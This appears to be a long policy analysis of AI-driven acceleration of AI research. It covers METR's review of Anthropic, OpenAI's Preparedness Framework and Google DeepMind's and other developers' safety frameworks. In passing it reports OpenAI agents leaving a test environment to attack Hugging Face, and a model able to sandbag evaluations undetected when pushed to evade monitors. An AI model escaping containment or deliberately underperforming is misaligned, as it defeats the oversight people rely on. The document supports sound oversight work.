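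A decent rival explanation is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice tasks, that OpenAI got a year earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models went through a very similar change in 2024, when their rate of improvement about doubled. The doubling came when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited it to AI coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but they did in late 2025.

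METR accepts part of this, since it thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, but its claim is about the present pace. The timing of Anthropic's coding gains fits that distinction. METR researcher Thomas Kwa notes that code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was probably helping too little in October 2025 to have started the acceleration, but it could well be sustaining it now. The most important question here is whether progress would have slowed down again without AI, and outsiders have little evidence on it.

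### Why researchers must have sped up much more

A doubled rate of progress means AI has sped up the researchers by more than a factor of two, as Linch argued. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates the speedup in three steps. Ajeya Cotra is also at METR, but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. **Algorithms have to make up for chips.** Cotra assumes that AI speeds up only the improvement of algorithms. If they used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total, as in the earlier example of the 27-fold gain. If they used to supply two-thirds, two and a half times is enough. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
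2. **Ideas need experiments.** Researchers have to test their ideas by running them on chips. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas. Research output is then the square root of labour multiplied by computing power. If computing power stays on its old path, tripling the output takes nine times the labour (3 × 3), and doubling it takes four times.
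3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Hiring used to offset this at the old pace, but human staff numbers are still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, the necessary gain is about tenfold.

Tenfold here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. This usually achieves more than having ten times as many researchers, because people on a team have to divide the work and keep each other informed.

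The second assumption affects the answer most. Kwa cites a similar formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 instead of a half. Tripling research output then takes a 7.4-fold gain in labour. With a weight of one-third, it would take a 27-fold gain. So someone who thinks a shortage of computing power severely limits research has to believe either that Anthropic's researchers have become vastly more productive or that AI did not cause the doubling.

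Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI is the main cause of the acceleration and concludes that the strongest claims about a computing bottleneck, made by some economists, must be wrong. He still thinks the bottleneck could start to limit progress later. He also suspects that some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which would reduce the labour gain that Cotra's argument requires.

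Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. It would be unwise to rely on these reports. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though most of them had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff have now.

Kwa's own estimate is much lower, at about 2.5-fold. It is based on the eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the same kind of formula gives a gain of 2.8 (the square root of 8), which Kwa lowers because AI probably helps less with the code that matters most. The estimate is for the second quarter of 2026 and assumes that AI helps only with coding, so it is partly a lower bound. Even so, two researchers at the same organisation, within a few months of each other,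 gave estimates of how much AI was helping that differ by a factor of four. Cotra then extrapolates from the higher figure towards superintelligence, which requires further assumptions.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been checking Anthropic's statements about automated research since the February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but rejected Anthropic's argument for it, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

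A large part of that evidence was a survey of how employees used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but on the basis of its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it, which by November looked like the most important of its objections.

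According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February case relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers therefore could not have checked much of the case. METR did not examine whether Anthropic had good reason to leave this material out. Anthropic planned to revise the public report in response to the criticisms.

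The second review covered the August report and appeared alongside the November assessment. This time METR saw a private version of the report and much other internal data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed the threshold it had designed as an early warning.

Brinsa compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly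 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was a defensible summary of its best guess. But a reader who knows that the threshold is a doubling will take "not yet" to mean that some distance remains, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, so a best guess just below 2 in August nearly met the policy's threshold. The public learned of this about three months later. Until then, only someone who had read both versions could have pointed it out, which is a good argument for outside reviewers.

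### What companies should measure and report

The figures that Anthropic publishes most often are weak guides to acceleration. In an October securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, up from more than 80% in May. That share cannot rise much further, so it could stay between 90% and 100% even if research sped up tenfold. The estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August is a better measure of who does the work, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

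Code counts have no ceiling, and they have other faults. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. Kwa describes colleagues generating programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. According to Anthropic's filing, engineers produced over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If that is comparable with the eightfold figure for the second quarter, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months, and hardly anyone would conclude that engineers became five times as useful. Kwa would like Anthropic to adjust its code counts for quality and to measure how researchers divide their time, because a shift of hours into or out of coding shows what is limiting their progress.

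Controlled trials ought to be the best method for measuring how much AI speeds up work, but they are becoming less reliable because people no longer want to work without AI. METR (2026) ran a later trial that randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. One participant admitted to leaving out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because they feared having to do them without AI. The trial therefore misses the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

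Surveys are easier to run, and their questions can be improved. METR (2026) has tried asking separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more useful work gets done). Someone who uses AI to finish many minor jobs quickly will report a large gain in speed and a small one in value. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI research. In its February review, METR had also asked Anthropic for larger samples, finer answer options and other leading indicators.

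Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR and found that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR has long rated tasks by how long people need to finish them. Its new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has to estimate the human time for the longest tasks, so the scale is less certain in the range where the best models now fall.

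Models looked less capable on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was unsurprised by the results. These findings matter for the twofold estimate because it covers only well-specified tasks. If models' judgement improves slowly, choosing what to research may become the bottleneck. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though its analysis of the bottlenecks is redacted.

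Dated index scores for all of a company's strongest models, including unreleased ones, look both useful and publishable. Anthropic let METR publish its scores, so it evidently does not consider them too sensitive. If every frontier developer reported such scores each quarter, outsiders could recalculate the slope and see whether other companies, for which there is far less evidence, are accelerating too.

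### What embedded evaluators can and cannot do

METR's assessment gives the public an estimate of the acceleration with error bars, a rough idea of its cause and a correction to the August report, but the public cannot check the reasoning about the cause. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their verdicts. The paper says this would let other companies copy what works, let scientists with no stake in going faster join the argument, and let everyone see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. The Anthropic assessment falls well short of this standard, while Cotra considers METR's August investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face fairly close to it.

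Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss. Evidence of how AI speeds up research also shows, to some extent, how to speed it up, and publishing it could push rivals to go faster. But this is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a government that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, a suggestion he takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together. Giving more people access might help resolve that uncertainty.

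Anthropic has since made the arrangement more formal. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access like an employee's, and likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand documents and penalise the bank. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Given how much it removed in November, it is not yet clear that these redactions will be narrow. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

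OpenAI announced something similar in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. If the scope leaves out the rate of progress, an evaluator could spend months inside the company and have nothing to report about acceleration.

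Demand for independent auditors who understand frontier training is about to rise. Reuters reported in December that six companies had told the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. METR's work at Anthropic took a little over half a person-year and covered one main question. Repeating it every quarter at six companies would occupy about thirteen people full time. That is a small number, but they would have to know frontier training well enough to challenge the staff who do it, and they could not work for a developer. Few others are in a position to notice if METR misreads the evidence. METR is already on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists, has assessed risks with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and works with the AI Security Institute in Britain and the European AI Office.

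## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI still has a rule that would stop it from developing a model because of AI research automation, while Anthropic has given up its own. The rule takes effect when models improve about five times as fast as in 2024, or when an AI agent surpasses human research scientists. A lower level would take effect much sooner, but it requires little beyond the security measures that OpenAI's recent models already need for other reasons.

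### Version 2 and the documents around it

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025 and still appears to be in force in December 2026. The first version came out in December 2023, and OpenAI made no changes in between, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

Version 2 covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is OpenAI's term for a model's ability to accelerate AI research. OpenAI previously grouped self-improvement with abilities such as self-copying and resisting shutdown, in a category called model autonomy. It made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid acceleration that is hard to track could cause severe harm by itself. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, leaving High and Critical.

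Since then OpenAI has supplemented the framework with other documents instead of revising it. In May 2026 it published a companion, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it promised to "evolve" the framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and says OpenAI is working on a framework to codify such practices. Codifying them would be a bigger change than anything in version 2, but so far OpenAI has offered only initial guidelines.

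### What High and Critical mean

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with their 2024 baseline. Fixing the baseline in 2024 is sensible because the standard would otherwise rise as researchers got used to better tools.

Critical means recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough:

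1. **Leading indicator:** OpenAI has a superhuman research-scientist agent.
2. **Lagging indicator:** the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. It must be able to sustain this for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

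At the High level, the framework lists only security controls as safeguards for self-improvement, including limiting who can reach the model, encrypting data, monitoring systems around the clock and hiring outside security auditors. For cybersecurity at the same level, OpenAI must also protect against a misaligned model before deploying it internally on a large scale. A model that speeds up every researcher in the company seems to need that protection at least as much. The framework mentions a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or above, but as a "potential response" in a research category that OpenAI is still developing.

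The security controls are also the same as those High requires for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI already treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in both areas when it released them in July 2026. If one of them had also reached High in self-improvement, OpenAI would have had to do almost nothing new. OpenAI says that by High it should have made significant progress on the large safety and security investments that Critical will require, but it does not say how much progress is enough.

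At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing version 2, points out that the company had not yet worked out its response to this level. Any halt would therefore last until OpenAI writes a standard and decides it has met it.

### Internal agents and who decides

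The framework covers internal deployment at least partly. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it will also test a version during development.

A new deployment, or a significant change to an existing one, triggers an assessment. This trigger is better suited to catching a dangerous model than a gradual change in how a company does research. If OpenAI's researchers ran ten times as many copies of a model that had already passed its tests, research might speed up considerably, but it is unclear whether anyone would have to assess the model again. The companion framework is even narrower, covering internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight.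 It lists self-improvement as a possible source of loss of control, but none of its three risk tiers refers to the rate of progress.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on the internal work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or session in which models could use tools.

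OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI adopted these rules outside the framework, but they probably do more than the framework to control research agents.

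Decisions start with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a deployment needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available, so a finding that a model is below a threshold does not need outside approval.

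OpenAI may also weaken the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that version 2 of the framework divided experts, and that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

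The clause makes most sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from an unprotected model, strict filters on a second model prevent less harm. But one company's loss of control over its research agents does not make a second loss of control less dangerous. OpenAI would also struggle to confirm much about a competitor's agents, because it can't see them work. Read strictly, the conditions should rarely permit weaker safeguards against self-improvement, but OpenAI's leadership decides how strictly to read them.

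### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI has had to apply the Critical level once, in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached that level. It confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI was right to act on its threshold before the evidence was conclusive. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, monitoring of all the model's tool use, and alignment tests it had to pass before wider internal use. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not comply until it complied. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

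The rule to "halt further development" proved less definite than it sounds. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it released Astra without doing so. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards elsewhere and so did not need to halt development further, though outsiders had no general Critical standard to check those safeguards against. Less than four weeks passed between the first concern and the release. In July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had already called on OpenAI to explain how the threshold works (Fortune, 2026).

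The episode also shows that restricting one model may do little to slow a company down. In the week after OpenAI tightened the rules on Astra, its reinforcement learning work used 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models and 17.2% more on other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

Version 2 does not make clear whether the halt applies only to the model that reaches the Critical threshold or to all frontier development. This is a serious weakness for self-improvement, because if the halt covers only that model, slightly weaker models could continue the research that produced the acceleration.

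### How recent models scored on self-improvement

None of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI introduced a new set of tests with them, because models were nearing the top score on one of the old tests and another contained problems that they could not have solved under test conditions. It used the same set in September for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of November's GPT-6.2 Astra:

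- **Debugging research.** The model looks for 41 real faults from OpenAI's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. This was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.
- **Writing kernels.** The model writes and speeds up the low-level programs that run calculations on OpenAI's own chips. OpenAI says that Astra performed strongly.
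- **Training a small language model.** The model has one chip and tries to reach a target quality as quickly as possible. The best human solution cuts the baseline training time by about 72%. Astra did better than Sol.
- **Improving an existing model.** The model has five hours and one chip to raise an open model's score on a benchmark, and chooses the data and training method itself. There are 12 combinations of model and benchmark.
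- **Machine learning competitions.** The model works on 72 practical problems, many of them from 2025 and 2026, and can submit up to three attempts to see how it is doing.

These are good engineering tests, but they cover only the more basic parts of AI research. OpenAI notes that a model that succeeds with a small training run has not shown that it can design and operate one at the frontier. The High threshold also concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers compared with 2024, while all five tests measure what the model can do by itself, so someone has to judge what the scores imply about that help. OpenAI allows for this by treating the scores as evidence for its Safety Advisory Group to weigh, so passing a test does not automatically place a model at High.

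A low score is also less reliable if the model can hide its ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI did not find that Astra had done this on the self-improvement tests, and its other tests suggested that Astra was better aligned than Sol. Still, under the framework, OpenAI should use methods that overcome such underperformance or assume a higher score. These precautions become more important as models improve.

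### Three agent-workdays for every human one

On 6 September, three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

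Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday and explains that it includes agents working in parallel and the subagents they start. The figure measures running time, so six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent solving the problem.

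Spending rose even faster. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a 250-day working year. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. A chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison shows the median at around $150 a day in June and part of July, then roughly quadrupling by late August.

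Other evidence in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents helped researchers. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since January 2025, though it also had more computing power. Researchers asked colleagues fewer technical questions, and one support team stopped holding its help sessions. But people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

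OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with these figures, and it does not estimate the rate of progress itself. Its agreements with outside assessors might eventually produce an estimate. Until then, nobody outside the company can tell whether its progress has accelerated by 20% or by a factor of two.

It is also hard to tell from the figures whether OpenAI has reached High. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, and the frequent interventions support OpenAI's view that its agents have not reached that level. But the definition concerns the effect on researchers, and several tireless interns might help a researcher as much as one experienced assistant. OpenAI could give a clearer answer by estimating how much more its researchers achieve than in 2024 and publishing the estimate with each classification.

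### The gap between High and a fivefold acceleration

OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a much larger speedup than the doubling that Anthropic counts as dramatic acceleration. The table below compares the two using the earlier example of a 9-fold effective scaleup in a baseline year, with computing power still growing 3-fold. The last column uses Cotra's square-root formula and leaves out the extra effort needed as ideas get harder to find.

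| Rate of progress | Time for 20 weeks of baseline progress | Effective scaleup in a year | Baseline years of algorithmic progress needed in one year | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 weeks | 9-fold | 1 | 1 times |
| Twofold (Anthropic's threshold) | 10 weeks | 81-fold | 3 | 9 times |
| Fivefold (OpenAI's Critical level) | 4 weeks | about 59,000-fold | 9 | 81 times |

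The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but a fivefold acceleration is clearly far more than two and a half times as hard to achieve as a twofold one. OpenAI's use of 2024 as its baseline may make the threshold even harder to reach. If nostalgebraist is right that reasoning models roughly doubled OpenAI's rate of improvement during 2024, that year was unusually fast.

Gradual acceleration could therefore become large before the lagging indicator showed it. Suppose a company starts at the 2024 pace and gets 50% faster every six months. It is moving more than twice as fast after one year and more than five times as fast after two. By then it has made about as much progress as it would have made in four years at the 2024 pace. If confirming that the new pace is sustainable takes three more months, the company makes another 15 months' worth of progress in that time.

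OpenAI has two ways to act sooner. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and the leading indicator could apply before progress is five times as fast. Both depend on recognising or forecasting a superhuman research scientist, and the five current tests measure little of the judgement such a scientist would need. OpenAI can also slow down without relying on a threshold. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in July and August, after the Hugging Face attack and before it suspected that Astra was Critical.

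One argument for a high threshold is that a company that had to stop at every modest acceleration would probably rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did with a promise it thought it could not keep alone. OpenAI reserves the halt for a pace at which it expects its current oversight to fail. But oversight could fail well before that. The framework has no level between High and a fivefold acceleration at which OpenAI must slow down, strengthen its monitoring or tell anyone. A company could progress three times as fast as in 2024 and still comply with nothing more than High security.

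The missing steps are more pressing because OpenAI is working towards an automated researcher. One that was better than people would meet the leading indicator, which would bring the company close to the point at which it must stop under its framework. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and it thinks that AI companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards it. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing test results for major deployments, but the company published its figures on agent workdays, spending and experiments voluntarily and can stop at any time.

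## Google DeepMind's framework and those of other developers

Before staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, use a sufficiently advanced model to automate AI research, someone must make a written case that doing so is safe. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly has an equivalent rule. The rule's weakness is that Google may not discover that a model is that advanced until research has already accelerated. Among other developers, Microsoft, Amazon and a start-up called Magic name AI research automation as a risk, while the leading Chinese companies have published no framework.

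### Two levels for AI research

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April 2026. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, and appears to be in force in December. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Two of the five concern AI research:

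- **Acceleration level 1:** people have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result.
- **Automation level 1:** the model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

For the acceleration level, Google DeepMind recommends the third of RAND's five security levels, with measures such as preventing anyone from accessing the model weights on their own. For the automation level, it recommends the fourth, which also involves isolating the weights and securing data centres more heavily, because a thief with such a model and enough computing power could soon build something far more dangerous. The company recommends less security for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a developer's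 tools and working methods, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief.

Both levels also call for a safety case, which is an argument, open to assessment by others, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety case might be based on how well the safeguards work against a model of that ability and how the model tends to behave.

Google's wording is open to interpretation. It doesn't quantify "substantially", whereas Anthropic specifies a doubling and OpenAI a fivefold acceleration. An acceleration like the one METR estimated at Anthropic would count as substantial on most readings, but Google could disagree without contradicting its own text. "Any team" could mean that one team is replaceable or that every team is. A model might replace a small group that optimises code long before it could replace the people who choose research directions.

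The security levels are recommendations too. Google DeepMind can accept less security than recommended if it judges its existing measures adequate, for example because they match what other developers apply to similar models. Google DeepMind also says that the whole field must adopt level 4.

### Internal use and the order of events

Google DeepMind explicitly counts automating AI research as a "high-risk internal deployment". Once a model has reached either level, the company may use it this way only after an internal body has reviewed the safety case and found the remaining risk acceptable. For self-improvement, OpenAI's High level requires only security controls. Google's rule does not cover further development, so Google could keep training the model without a safety case as long as it considered the weights secure enough.

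A model reaches the acceleration level only after people have used it and progress has sped up. The safety case therefore comes too late for the use that caused the acceleration, and the developer can only use it to decide whether that use continues. Anthropic avoids this problem by also counting an expected doubling in the pace of progress.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, the company prepares a response plan, which usually means applying the safeguards. If the company thinks the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may instead plan to move the alert threshold.

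The company may also test more often if progress becomes too fast for its safety margin. This is sensible, but the company has not committed to doing it.

Version 3.1 added a lower tier of tracked capability levels. A model reaches one of these levels when Google DeepMind cannot rule out that the model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including in high-risk internal use, and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if it finds the risk unacceptable. This tier may do more to control research agents than the acceleration level, because it applies based on a model's abilities, even if research has not yet sped up.

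The timetable for full assessments is less suited to internal use. Google DeepMind does a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, but may skip it for a small release to trusted testers. It also checks new versions for significant gains after each round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. But if a company kept its best model to itself for longer, as Toner and colleagues expect under acceleration, it could postpone the full assessment while using the model for research. Google DeepMind says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", which allows but does not require an earlier assessment.

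For the two research levels, the company can use evidence of its own progress alongside test results. It reasons that nobody else is likely to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than Google does. This is a good approach, since tests of isolated tasks are weak evidence of how fast a whole laboratory is progressing.

### What Google DeepMind found in Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Limiting outside access reduces the risk of misuse but does not slow research if Google's own staff can still use the model.

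Google DeepMind's assessment followed in October, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was starting to automate some components of the research, with people still involved. On that evidence, Argon has not reached the acceleration level and does not seem to have reached the automation level. The findings do not show whether Argon is close enough to either level to trigger an alert.

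The term "end-to-end" matters because faster coding alone may barely raise the rate of progress. Even so, the contrast with Anthropic is striking, since METR estimated a near doubling there only weeks later. Google may be automating its research more slowly, or it may be measuring something different. A published estimate with a baseline and a margin of error would help show which. Google DeepMind's report has a separate heading for independent outside testing in its parts on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but not in its assessment of AI research automation.

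### Who decides at Google

Google DeepMind describes its internal governance in one short paragraph. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating concerns, but does not name a person or committee with the power to stop a model. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, but calls this section thin and notes that much still depends on the company's own judgement.

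Governments may learn little from Google DeepMind under its framework. The company "aims" to inform them if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The framework would not require the company to tell anyone if its research accelerated sharply and it believed the risk was under control.

Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on a Russian technology site, that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move from DeepMind to the Google division that handles public policy and government relations, starting in September. The move could make them more independent of the people who build the models, but it also puts them in a division whose job includes presenting Google favourably to governments.

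### How the other developers compare

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, checking each for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. It is a useful record of what companies have written, but it does not test whether they follow it. Meta and xAI have since revised their frameworks.

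The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on what they do as well as what they publish. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 for 37 indicators and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Readers can easily check the index's factual findings, such as whether a framework exists. The grades are expert judgements, and readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

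The table combines the two sources. The second and third columns refer to December 2025 unless they give a later date. If a framework has no threshold for AI research automation, the last column describes its general provisions.

| Developer | Does it name AI research automation as a risk? | Is there a threshold for it? | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, two levels (April 2026) | Recommended security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
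| Microsoft | Yes, under "advanced autonomy" | Yes, on a scale from low to critical | Safeguards that depend on the level; conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | "Appropriate safeguards"; conditions for halting deployment only |
| Magic (US) | Yes | Yes, but only illustrative | Strong safeguards; conditions for halting development |
| Meta | No, but it had provisions on loss of control by June 2026 | No | Development stops if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
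| xAI | No, but it names loss of control | No | Conditions for halting deployment |
| Naver (South Korea) | No, but it names loss of control | No | Conditions for halting deployment |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | No | No | Conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Nvidia | No | No | Conditions for halting development |
| Cohere (Canada) | No | No | Security and deployment safeguards, with no conditions for halting |
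| Mistral (France) | No full framework by June 2026 | No | Nothing published |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (China) | No published framework by June 2026 | No | Nothing published |

Amazon names the risk more directly than Microsoft, but METR found no conditions for halting development in Amazon's framework. This omission matters for a model that speeds up research inside the company and is never sold. Magic promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models, so its thresholds were still incomplete.

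Meta's framework omits AI research automation because of how Meta identified risks. In the version METR read, Meta started from specific catastrophes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" them. AI research automation is easy to miss with this method because its danger is indirect.

A framework that names loss of control as a risk still needs a rule on acceleration, because a company could test whether its models resist being shut down without tracking how fast its research is going. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no data on AI research abilities. It also found no procedure linking a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment, although METR had recorded conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because METR checks whether a provision exists, while the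 institute's panel judges whether it would work. xAI had also revised its framework between the two assessments.

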